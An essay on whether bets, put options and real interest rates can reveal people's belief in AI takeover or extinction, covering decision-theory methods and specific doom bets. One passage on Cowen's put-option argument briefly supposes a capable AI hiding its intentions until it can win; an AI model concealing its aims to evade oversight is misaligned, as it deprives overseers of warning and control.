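Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover at 35%, and Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction if one happens at 25%. This example combines the two estimates and assumes, for simplicity, that any extinction would come before the bet is settled. If survivors would value money as people do now, λ averages 0.75 and Shlegeris's bets would imply a 29% chance of takeover. If survivors would be poor enough to value money four times as much, λ averages 3 and his bets would imply 62%. If a takeover would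 make human property worthless, they would imply 0%. All three results are consistent with his stated 35%, so a critic who wants to infer his credence from his bets must first find out what he thinks life after a takeover would be like.

Cowen's remark about put options can be read the same way. He replied to Chivers that visible trouble would come before anyone died, which implies that λ is well above zero when the options pay. If that is right, declining to buy them is some evidence about belief, but it is no evidence if the disaster would come without warning.

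### Asking about choices nobody can make

If an observer could learn λ separately, the formula would give the credence. Karni and Schmeidler proposed a way to do this around 1980 in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, and Baccelli explains it in three steps. First, the decision theorist records Smith's ordinary choices among bets on the operation. For each outcome, these show only the product of its probability and the value of money in it. Smith then compares imaginary lotteries over combined outcomes, such as a 50% chance of "$100 and she has survived" and a 50% chance of "$0 and she has died". Each lottery specifies its own probabilities, so his answers depend only on how much he values each combination, not on his beliefs. Finally, the theorist divides the products by these values to get Smith's probabilities. The method works only if Smith ranks sums of money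 within each outcome the same way in both exercises.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, tried a less demanding version, in which the person considers bets under a single hypothetical set of probabilities. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, found that this doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the researcher picks the hypothetical probabilities arbitrarily. The original system does guarantee one, but it requires people to compare options they could never actually choose between. For instance, Smith has to say whether he prefers $100 with his wife certainly alive to no money with his wife certainly dead.

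For an AI researcher, the equivalent is to ask how much an extra $1,000 would be worth in an ordinary 2040 and in 2040 after a takeover. The answer would be self-reported, so a critic who distrusts the researcher's 30% has no obvious reason to trust the researcher's λ, although people probably have less to gain by distorting it. For extinction, the method can at least show whether someone ignores a bet because they think the event won't happen or because money would be useless to them if it did. According to Baccelli, it can't assign a probability to the event when money would be useless.

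### Very large stakes

Another remedy is to raise the stakes. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni 1999) and *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni 1999) describe procedures for doing so. Suppose a person will be richer in one outcome than in another for reasons the observer can't see. If there is a limit to how good or bad money can make their life, then when the possible gains and losses are enormous, winning rather than losing matters almost equally to them in both outcomes, and the probabilities implied by their bets approach their beliefs. Tsakas objects that such an experiment would be extremely expensive unless the stakes were hypothetical.

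Besides being expensive, larger bets don't help if a catastrophe would halve the value of *every* sum, as for the downhearted husband, because λ then stays at one half. After extinction, a trillion dollars would be as useless as one dollar. Jaffray and Karni also have a procedure that first infers a person's hidden wealth from their choices. That could help with a researcher who owns shares in an AI company, but not with one who would simply care less about money after a catastrophe.

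### Finding only the direction of the error

Tsakas's 2021 paper describes a way to use one more choice to find out whether a rewarded forecast is too high or too low, but not by how much. In the AI case, the experimenter could offer a forecaster two coin tosses involving a $10,000 prize and a $10,000 donation to a group that makes catastrophe slightly less likely. One toss delivers both or neither, and the other delivers exactly one of the two. A forecaster for whom money is worth more if there is no catastrophe will choose "both or neither", because the prize then comes with the donation. That choice shows that the earlier forecast was too low, while choosing the other toss shows that it was too high.

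In principle this works even for extinction, but Tsakas's examples involve things like election campaigns, which a donation might plausibly affect. If $10,000 lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, choosing the right toss is worth about five millionths of a dollar to the forecaster, which gives them almost no reason to choose carefully.

### Tsakas's proxy method

The 2025 paper proposes a way to recover the whole belief from real choices. The method is to ask about a proxy, something related to the outcome that the person doesn't care about once they know the outcome.

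In the earlier example, suppose the woman's paralyzed husband enters a clinical trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a promising drug and otherwise receives a placebo, and she isn't told which he got. She cares very much whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which treatment he had. So within each outcome, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, and her bets about the treatment reflect her beliefs.

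The experimenter asks her how likely it is that he got the drug, supposing he recovers, and pays her for accuracy only if he does recover. She says 80%. The experimenter also asks her the same question supposing he stays paralyzed, and pays her for accuracy only if he does. She says 40%.

Her two answers must average out to the known 50%. If *x* is her overall probability of recovery, then 0.8*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.5, so *x* is 25%. That fixes all four combinations:

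| | Recovers | Stays paralyzed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20% | 30% |
| Placebo | 5% | 45% |

The 25% includes the hope the trial gave her. The placebo has no effect, so her original belief is the probability she gives to his recovery if he got it. That is 5% out of 50%, or 10%. Taking her indifference about the insurance at face value would have suggested 90%.

Baccelli concluded in 2015 that when a person can't influence an event, the problem can't be completely solved from choices alone, and the observer also needs preferences of the kind Karni and Schmeidler use. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli found an exception for some people who don't maximize expected utility, such as those who hold a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the worst of them. These people use different probabilities for different bets, so a single rescaling of their utilities may not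 fit all their choices. Baccelli still considered the problem unsolvable for people who do maximize expected utility.

Tsakas's method avoids impossible comparisons, but it needs assumptions that choices can't confirm: that the woman is indifferent to the treatment once she knows the outcome, that she accepts the 50%, and that the placebo doesn't change her belief. Tsakas acknowledges this and argues that these assumptions are much easier to defend than the assumption that she doesn't care about her husband's health. This seems right, so Baccelli's conclusion still holds in a weaker form. Observed choices are never enough by themselves, but an observer can supplement them with a plausible assumption about a drug trial instead of a report on choices nobody could face.

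### The proxy method and AI catastrophe

No clinical trial exists for AI takeover, but Tsakas describes a proxy that an experimenter can build for almost any question. To adapt this proxy to a takeover that leaves people alive, the experimenter would ask a group of specialists whether the takeover will happen by 2040, then put a red ball in an urn for each yes and a green ball for each no. The experimenter would then add equal numbers of meaningless red and green balls, draw one ball, and show the forecaster that it is red. The experimenter would also tell the forecaster that half of the red balls represent real predictions.

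Suppose the forecaster gives a 75% chance that the ball was a real prediction if the takeover happens, and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't. The same arithmetic as before gives a 40% overall chance of takeover after seeing the ball, and 20% if the ball was meaningless, so the forecaster's own credence is 20%. The result is the same whether money after a takeover is worth half or four times its present value, so the method solves the problem of λ for survivors, as long as someone can still pay them.

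But the answers have to be very precise. If the forecaster says 70% instead of 75%, the inferred credence rises from 20% to 27%. If they say 80%, it falls to 14%. Few people could confidently choose between these three answers when asked about a ball in an urn. The forecaster would also have to wait until 2040 for the reward. Simply asking for the credence may well be more accurate unless there is a particular reason to suspect a lie.

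The method fails for extinction, because nobody could collect the reward for the answer about the ball if everyone died. Tsakas's main result assumes that the person cares about money in every possible outcome, and Tsakas suggests leaving out any outcome where this is false. Leaving out extinction gives survival a probability of 100%, which is the same mistake the decision theorist made about the devastated husband.

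An experimenter can still reward an answer about *survival*, and with the right proxy that answer sets a minimum for the forecaster's credence in extinction. Suppose a government tosses a coin to decide whether to run a large safety program. A forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at 30% without the program and 15% with it, so the chances of survival are 70% and 85%. The experimenter asks only for the probability that the program did *not* run, given that humanity survives, and pays in 2040 for accuracy. The forecaster's truthful answer is 70/(70 + 85), or about 45%.

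The experimenter sees only the 45%, but can work out from it that the forecaster thinks survival is 45/55, or about 82%, as likely without the program as with it. Survival with the program can't be more than 100% likely, so the forecaster must give survival without it at most an 82% chance, and extinction at least 18%. The forecaster's actual estimate of extinction without the program is 30%, but even the 18% minimum shows that the forecaster privately expects some danger.

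A weaker program would reveal much less. If it lowered the risk only from 30% to 28%, the minimum would be about 3%. No government is likely to toss such a coin. An experimenter could use a green ball from the urn instead, but the result would then depend on how much the forecaster trusts the specialists. If the forecaster thinks the specialists know nothing, the minimum is zero, no matter how likely the forecaster thinks extinction is.

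## Testing belief with an end-of-the-world bet

People can bet on extinction if the optimist pays in advance. The pessimist can use the money right away and pays back a larger sum if humanity is still alive on an agreed date. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has made two such bets, says they are easy to arrange and doubts that pessimists take their own views seriously.

### Three bets

In January 2017 Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would still owe the money if AI took over but left survivors, whatever their living conditions.

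Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016. Caplan had never lost a public bet, so Yudkowsky asked him for one that Caplan could win only if the world survived. Yudkowsky explained under the announcement that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds.

The second bet was much larger. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to prefer animal charities to AI safety, puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, told him that human-level AI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of then causing doom. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization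 he chooses.

Colbourn then accepted Caplan's terms too. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and that Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if people survive | Deadline | Yearly interest above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 1, 2030 | 5.5% |
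| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 1, 2030 | 19% or more |

All three pessimists owe double what they received. Despite that ratio, the bets don't test whether they give doom at least a 50% chance, for the reason shown in the last column.

### Why the probability cancels

The economist Scott Sumner raised the problem on the day Caplan announced the first bet, asking, "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" Ordinary loans would also go unpaid after human extinction, so a pessimist who wants money now can get the same protection by borrowing from a bank.

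Suppose the pessimist wants an amount *X*. Under the bet they will owe *R* times *X* if humanity survives, and under a bank loan they will owe *L* times *X*. Let *p* be their credence in extinction before the money is due, and *m* the value of a dollar to them at that date, if they are alive, relative to a dollar today. Then

value of bet = *X* − (1 − *p*) × *m* × *R* × *X*

value of loan = *X* − (1 − *p*) × *m* × *L* × *X*

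The bet is better than the bank loan by (1 − *p*) × *m* × (*L* − *R*) × *X*. Unless *p* is 100%, this is positive when the loan carries more interest than the bet and negative when it carries less. Someone who gives doom a 1% chance should therefore make the same choice as someone who gives it 90%, based only on which interest rate is lower. *Loans are bets on doom* works this out for a bet that doubles the money in ten years, which is a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end.

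The optimist's credence also cancels. Caplan could have invested his $100 instead, but extinction would have wiped out that investment too. He described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and said he would gladly have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect if it ended, whatever the cause.

### Savings and the 50% cutoff

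Many pessimists don't need a lender, because they have savings. Grilo assumes that shares return 5% a year after inflation. At that rate, someone who takes €10,000 out of shares in June 2024 and spends it will be about €12,000 poorer in January 2028 if the world survives. Someone who raises the same €10,000 through Grilo's bet will be €20,000 poorer. If the world ends, both have had €10,000 to spend and neither pays anything. Spending savings is therefore better than taking the bet at every probability of doom short of certainty. The 2017 terms were less harsh, since $100 in shares would have grown to about $188 by 2030, but spending savings was still better than taking that bet.

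The choice depends on *p* only for a person who has no savings and can't borrow elsewhere, so that refusing the bet means going without the money. This person should accept if 1 is greater than 2 × *m* × (1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/(2*m*)

For people without savings or credit, the cutoff is 50% if a dollar is worth the same to them at both dates. With the saving model's 2% yearly impatience, it falls to 46% for Grilo's bet. But these people often expect to be better off later. A student who expects to spend twice as much by 2028, and has γ = 2, values a dollar then a quarter as much as a dollar now. For that student, repaying double is a good deal even if the chance of catastrophe is zero.

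### Repayment, collateral and timing

The people whose beliefs this bet could measure are the ones least able to repay it. One critic of Grilo's bet argued that a pessimist who expects the world to end by the deadline has no reason to own anything on that date, so nobody should trust them to pay. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile for him if he could count on getting at least 60% of the money. Extinction would also destroy his alternative investment, so this threshold applies to Colbourn's reliability in a world that survives. Grilo's acceptance is therefore better evidence of his trust in Colbourn than of his beliefs about AI.

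Colbourn answered that he valued his reputation more than the stakes. He also offered his house as security, but had heard that a court would probably not enforce the contract. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a way to make enforcement easier. bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn separately promised gifts of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028. Both gifts are adjusted for inflation and conditional on more than a billion people being alive. bruce considered the implied odds less favorable than Grilo's, but the interest rate is again about 21% because the first installment comes after only 16 months.

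Setting money aside as a guarantee solves the trust problem but defeats the purpose of the bet, because a pessimist who receives €10,000 and locks up €20,000 has less to spend than before. Colbourn replied that he meant to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, since he gave humanity roughly even odds of lasting another five years. This explains why he could afford to lock up €20,000, but he could instead have donated half of it and kept the rest. The bet leaves him richer than this alternative only if his investments more than double by the deadline. Colbourn expected them to, citing start-ups and cryptocurrency. If that was why he took the bet, he was betting on his investments, and the same bet would have suited someone with equally high hopes for cryptocurrency and no fear of AI.

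A pessimist can also lose the bet by being right about the danger but wrong about the date. Grilo reports that Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so Colbourn could have to pay €20,000 a few months before the extinction he predicted. Colbourn said he would have preferred five years but made an exception to get the first large bet done. Repaying double after five years is also cheaper, at about 15% interest a year. *You can't really bet on doom* adds that an economic boom may precede a collapse, so the optimist may look most convincing just when the debt falls due.

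### Betting as a signal

Commenters told Colbourn that he could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000 four years later. He answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might go above 15%. Even at 15%, the debt would have grown to only about €16,700 by January 2028. But Colbourn also said his "major motivation" was to signal publicly how serious he was, not to borrow cheaply. He had hoped to bet against an enthusiast for faster AI development rather than a fellow altruist, and thought a smaller sum would have attracted less attention. He also thought money would do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than twice as much in 2028.

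One critic thought it slightly bad to present a losing bet as a statement of belief when the real return is publicity. The complaint is fair, but accepting the bet is still weak evidence of sincerity, because a sincere pessimist expects to lose less on it than a pretender does. If Colbourn's investments earn an ordinary 5%, the bet costs him about €8,000 more than donating his own savings, but only if the world survives. Someone who expected no danger would count on losing the full €8,000, while someone who gave doom a 50% chance would expect to lose half that. The bet can't establish a figure like 50%, though, because an observer doesn't know how much the publicity was worth to Colbourn.

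Smaller bets are weaker evidence of belief. Silas Barta, commenting on the 2017 bet, mocked the idea of proving sincerity about the gravest matters with a trivial sum. The extra cost to Yudkowsky was around $12. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, in which two people staked $5,000 against $25,000, also argued that small bets are cheap signals. Colbourn sent a much costlier signal outside betting when he donated $180,000 to PauseAI, as he reports in *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*. He will not get that money back whether or not the world ends.

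Refusing the bet reveals even less about a person's estimate than accepting it does. A pessimist with savings should turn down Grilo's terms whether their estimate is 5% or 95%, and so should one who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere or doesn't want to owe money if the world survives. Caplan remarks that for nine years nobody but Yudkowsky had tried to make the bet with him, although Colbourn said in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan without success. Even if Caplan's count were right, the shortage of takers would mostly show that pessimists saw the bet as an expensive loan.

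### Should sincere pessimists borrow heavily?

Caplan's better argument is that if loans are bets on doom, pessimists should be borrowing. He has "never met an AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks doomers would obviously borrow this way if they took their view seriously.

In the saving model, someone who has used up their savings and spends the same amount every year gains from borrowing a little more when the yearly hazard rate of extinction (*h*) plus ordinary impatience exceeds the interest rate. If they can borrow at 10% above inflation and their impatience is 2%, they gain only if *h* is at least about 7.5%. If the hazard is constant, that means a 53% chance of extinction within ten years. Most respondents to the expert surveys gave estimates far below that.

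People who do hold such estimates would normally spend their savings before borrowing. In the model, the worker with $100,000 in savings and an $80,000 salary spends about $97,000 in the first year if they give extinction a 50% chance within ten years and expect the danger to continue. They could go on for several years before needing a loan. If they give it a 90% chance within five years, they spend about $390,000, and their savings would be gone in months. Caplan is right about what a worker with this higher estimate would want to do, but the model assumes the worker can borrow at 4% against thirty years of future wages, and no bank offers such a loan to pay for vacations.

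Caplan also assumes that pessimists would borrow to enjoy themselves. But when Colbourn made his first bet, he offered to borrow up to $250,000 for campaigning, and to sell a rental house if he had to repay it. Someone who believes that campaigning might prevent extinction can use borrowed money without running into the diminishing returns of private spending. Heavy borrowing is therefore more attractive to them than it is in the model, provided they can find a lender and a project that needs the money.

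### Lermen's proposal to bet on protective policy

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen suggested that pessimists should bet on events that make survival more likely. They might bet that the United States will impose a moratorium on data centers before 2030, or reach a serious agreement on AI with China. If the moratorium passes, the pessimist wins money and expects to live longer to use it. If it fails, they lose money that they were less likely to live to spend. Anyone who thinks Congress won't pass the moratorium can take the other side, and no one has to pay in advance or trust the pessimist to repay them later.

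Suppose, for example, that a pessimist agrees with the market that a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and thinks humanity has a 90% chance of survival with it and 40% without. They can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the moratorium passes. They have a 0.1 × 0.9 chance of both winning and living to spend the dollar, so the ticket is worth 9 cents to them. A dollar kept in savings is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 45 cents. The ticket is therefore worth as much to them as 20 cents of savings, but it costs only 10 cents on the market.

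So Lermen's bet is a good use of money that the pessimist was going to save. Spending the money now is better, since 10 cents spent today is worth 10 cents and the ticket is worth only 9. A pessimist who has already stopped saving has no reason to buy the ticket.

Like the coin toss over a safety program, the proposal can set a minimum for someone's credence in extinction. Suppose an observer knew that the pessimist accepted the market's 10% chance of a moratorium, and saw that they would pay up to 20 cents. The observer could work out that the pessimist thinks survival is 2.25 times as likely with the moratorium as without it. Since survival with it can't be more than 100% likely, the pessimist must put survival without it at 44% at most, and extinction at 56% or more. But this inference depends on the pessimist accepting the 10%. People disagree about what Congress will do, and someone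 who pays 20 cents may simply think a moratorium is more likely than the market price implies.

It is also unclear which side of the bet to take. Governments might pass a moratorium only after a frightening accident, so its passage could mean that survival is less likely. One commenter pointed out that someone who wants money to reduce the risk needs it most when a policy is close to passing or needs more work. The money is of little use if excellent laws have removed the danger or if the cause is hopeless, so this person may not know which way to bet. Another noted that $100 staked on a moratorium can't support the campaign for one, and that the bet gives the person on the other side a reason to block the moratorium.

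### Bets on earlier milestones

Pessimists can also bet on events they expect well before any catastrophe, while money still has its ordinary uses. The largest recent example is *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, real US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. Growth that only makes up for a recession doesn't count, and AI systems would be excluded from the population figure if statisticians ever included them. Nobody pays until the bet settles, so it involves no loan whose interest rate could obscure the bettors' beliefs.

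At those odds, the side that expects fast growth breaks even at a credence of 20%, if a dollar is worth the same to them either way. But explosive growth could easily change what a dollar is worth to them. By the formula for state-dependent bets, a person with γ = 2 who would spend twice as much after such growth needs a credence of 50% to accept. If they would instead lose their job and live on half as much, 6% is enough. MacAskill avoids this complication by having any winnings go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks, although the bet's value then depends on how much good a donation could still do.

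This bet also can't check someone's credence in disaster if progress is rapid, only their credence in rapid progress, and a critic wants to know both. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI's effects on the world economy are dramatic enough by the end of 2044, and Caplan deliberately makes no distinction between good and bad effects. The writer Freddie deBoer proposed a bet that the American economy will still look normal in February 2029. According to *zeshen's Shortform*, deBoer wins only if every condition on a list holds, including unemployment of 18% or less and no occupational category losing half its jobs. zeshen would take deBoer's side on everything except the occupational condition, because some categories are so small that one of them could well shrink that much. So someone might bet against deBoer without expecting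 a catastrophe.

A bet can also be made for a prize other than money. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considered paying a skeptic in advance for a promise. If the skeptic later came to agree with him, they would publicly admit that he had been right and give him a platform. This could happen early enough for the attention to be useful. The offer would show that he expected to persuade people, but the price would depend on how much he wanted an audience as well as on how soon he expected powerful AI.

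## Testing belief with investments and market prices

Pessimists who can't find someone to bet with can bet through the stock market, and Cowen's remark about put options is part of a fuller argument that they should. His proposal avoids the main problem with end-of-the-world bets because it involves no loan and pays out while the pessimist can still spend the money.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a fund that holds the whole American stock market trades at $100 a share, and the right to sell a share at $50 at any time in the next year costs 20 cents. If the fund falls to $30, the owner can buy a share for $30, sell it for $50 and keep $20, a hundred times what the put cost. If the fund never falls below $50, the put expires worthless. Traders call a put like this "out of the money" because the fixed price is below the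 current one.

Cowen suggests in Marginal Revolution that worried people spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keep the rest of their money in shares. At the prices above, $5,000 of puts would bring in $500,000 in the crash. If no crash comes, the buyer has paid for insurance they didn't need. Cowen thinks bets *against* the market are the ones that "reveal your true soul". He doesn't accept shares in AI companies as a substitute, because they can earn an ordinary return even if their owner is completely wrong about AI.

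In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen answers several excuses for not buying put options, some of them from the podcaster Rob Wiblin. People who don't know when disaster will strike don't need options that last ten years, since they can buy some now and more later. If people can't tell which companies will suffer, Cowen thinks the risk they are describing is not very systemic. If the world ends suddenly, buyers who paid for the puts out of savings have given up nothing they would have enjoyed.

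The most serious excuse is that AI will take over without warning. Cowen finds it strange that someone who already sees the danger would expect nobody else to notice as incidents multiply. His objection is strong against people whose fear comes from watching current systems misbehave, but weaker against those who think a capable AI would hide its intentions until it could win, and so expect few public incidents. But much less than a takeover can frighten investors. *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a blog post by Citrini Research imagining an AI-driven financial crisis in 2028 briefly shook Wall Street and hurt software shares. Cowen dismissed the post's economics, but the episode supports his view that fear of AI can affect share prices long before any disaster.

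### The case for owning shares

Chivers, who mostly expects a boom, sees no sense in betting against shares. The journalist Matthew Yglesias has found that other people worried about AI safety also invest for a boom. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), he recalls that they advised him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and to get a job at Anthropic that came with stock. Some of them recommend out-of-the-money *call* options on the whole market, which pay off if prices rise sharply.

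Yglesias explains that these people believe both that AI will transform the economy and that it has a real chance of causing extinction. Although extinction matters more for policy, the transformation matters more for investment. An investor who disagreed with them would say that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism. Their Nvidia shares are therefore good evidence that they expect AI to transform the economy, but almost no evidence that they believe it could cause extinction.

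A mathematical version of the case for shares comes from the blog Model Thinking, which Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) excerpts at length. An investor divides their savings among a safe bond, an AI stock and a non-AI stock. A higher chance of doom makes the investor save less, but doesn't change how they divide what they do save. With only one kind of stock, the standard formula is

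fraction in stocks = (μ − *r*) / (γσ²)

Here μ is the expected return on stocks, *r* is the return on the bond, σ measures how much stock returns vary, and γ is the caution parameter from the saving model. The formula doesn't include the rate of extinction. If stocks return five percentage points more than bonds, σ is 20% and γ is 2, the investor should hold 62.5% in stocks whatever their estimate of doom, short of certainty.

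The formula assumes that stocks stay as safe and profitable as before while the danger grows, which Cowen would deny. But a small chance of a crash makes only a modest difference. Adding a 0.5% yearly chance that stocks lose 70% of their value lowers the fraction the investor should hold in stocks from 62.5% to about 55%. The yearly chance would have to reach about 7% before the investor should own no stocks, and go higher still before they should bet against the market overall. So worriers have a good answer to anyone who says they should make that bet. Cowen lets them keep their shares and asks only that they insure against a crash.

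### What buying a put reveals

A put that pays 100 times its price breaks even on average if it has a 1% chance of paying in a given year. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance over the next ten years and thinks a quarter of the possible catastrophes would begin with a crash that leaves time to cash in the puts and use the money. That implies a 5% chance of such a crash over ten years, or about 0.5% a year. Each dollar spent on puts would return about 50 cents on average, so this person should not buy them, even if they sincerely believe the 20% estimate.

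Someone who agrees with Cowen that most bad scenarios would include such a crash should decide differently at the same 20%.

| Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Proportion that begin with a usable crash | Yearly chance that the put pays | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 0.5% | $0.50 |
| 20% | 75% | 1.5% | $1.50 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5% | $0.50 |
| 15% | 80% | 1.2% | $1.20 |

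On these figures, a person who thinks catastrophe is 15% likely should buy the puts, but a person who thinks it is 50% likely should not. An observer judging by their purchases would wrongly conclude that the first person was more worried.

Puts also pay in crashes unrelated to catastrophe. After an AI-oriented hedge fund lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026, Cowen argued in The Free Press that major AI companies could go bankrupt without stopping AI, just as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. Someone who considers AI overrated and gives a deep enough collapse a 2% chance each year should buy the puts even if they don't fear extinction. If the worried buyer in the first row gives ordinary crashes another 0.3% a year, the total is 0.8% and the puts are still a bad purchase, but at 0.6% the total is 1.1% and they are worth buying.

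The threshold also depends on how much the buyer values money after the crash. If they lost their job in the crash and halved their spending, each dollar would be worth four times as much to them (with γ = 2), and the threshold would fall from a 1% yearly chance to 0.25%. If the money came so close to the catastrophe that they valued it at half, the threshold would rise to 2%. Cowen's point about sudden death helps his case only slightly. In the first row, catastrophes without a usable crash have a 15% chance over the decade, so savings meant to be left alone for ten years have a 15% chance of being useless anyway. This lowers the threshold from 1% to about 0.85%.

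Declining to buy puts therefore counts against someone's sincerity only if they have also said that markets would probably crash before a catastrophe and that they could still use the money. Cowen's challenge is fair to such people, but he addresses it to worriers in general, many of whom have said neither.

### What doom and growth should do to interest rates

Instead of looking at one person's investments, an observer can look at prices, which depend on the choices of millions of investors. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are the best price to watch. The prospect of either doom or abundance discourages saving, so borrowers have to offer more interest. In the symbols of the saving model, with *g* for the growth rate of the economy, the rule is

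*r* = ρ + *h* + γ*g*

If ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the real rate is 3% with 2% growth and no extinction risk. If everyone expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If they expected 2% growth and a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, *h* would be 6.9% and the rate 9.9%. The 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and none of the real rates in the data used by Chow and his co-authors had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was further off than many forecasters thought, or investors were making an enormous mistake from which better-informed people could profit.

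*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same argument against forecasts of early human-level AI, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with such AI arriving within 20 years. But a one-year rate reflects only what people expect over the coming year. The 30-year rate of 1.6%, which the paper also cites, is much better evidence.

Low real rates conflict with explosive growth or a high chance of extinction soon, if investors expect either, but they hardly conflict with the usual survey answers. A 5% chance of extinction over 100 years adds only 0.05 percentage points to the rate, too little to detect among the other things that move bond prices. Experts' growth forecasts are mostly modest too. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a study in which the median forecast across several groups of experts was 2.5% a year. By the rule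 above, that would raise the real rate by half a percentage point compared with 2% growth.

The rule also covers only extinction. People who expected a disaster to leave them alive but poor would have a reason to save, and Chow and colleagues accept that such risks are thought to lower real rates. An AI takeover with survivors could therefore push rates in the opposite direction from one that killed everyone. The evidence for the theory is also stronger for growth than for extinction risk. In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues support the link between real rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89. Their search of earlier research had found essentially nothing on the link between real rates and extinction risk.

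Even the prediction that faster growth would raise interest rates has become less certain. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". New kinds of goods, for example, could give people a reason to keep saving. In Maresca's first model, households save more in order to own capital when AI arrives, and interest rates reach up to 16%. In his second, AI mostly benefits people who own risky assets. Growth in that model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If the same expectation can produce a rate of 16% or nearly zero, a low rate is weak evidence about what investors expect.

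### Why a trader may not correct the price

Market prices are usually informative because someone who knows better can make money by trading until the price is right. Extinction weakens this incentive. If a bond trader somehow learned that everyone will die in 2036, long-term bonds would be overpriced, and the trader could sell borrowed bonds now and buy them back after the price falls. But the price will fall only if other investors come to share the trader's belief, and this must happen early enough for the trader to enjoy the profit.

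A trader who expects explosive growth has a milder version of the same problem. The bet may pay off, but by then the trader could be so rich that the winnings hardly matter.

People who are convinced of the danger could also raise rates by spending their savings, but there are too few of them to have much effect. If 10,000 people each spent an extra $100,000 a year, they would remove $1 billion a year from the world's savings. The five largest American technology firms alone spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Rates would rise noticeably only if the fear spread to a large part of the public, or if traders expected it to.

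This is a good objection to treating the interest rate as a forecast of extinction, but like the defense against Cowen's puts, it assumes that investors won't become alarmed until it is too late to profit. If accidents or very fast growth alarm them several years before extinction, rates will rise in time for the trader to make money. Someone who expects that kind of warning can't dismiss low rates by arguing that nobody can profit from betting on extinction.

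### Bond yields around AI model releases

It is easier to see whether interest rates move in response to AI news than to say how high they should be. The July 2026 version of the study by Andrews and Farboodi examines how yields on US government bonds (the interest rates buyers earn) moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If these releases made investors expect either doom or explosive growth sooner, the rule of Chow and colleagues implies that yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

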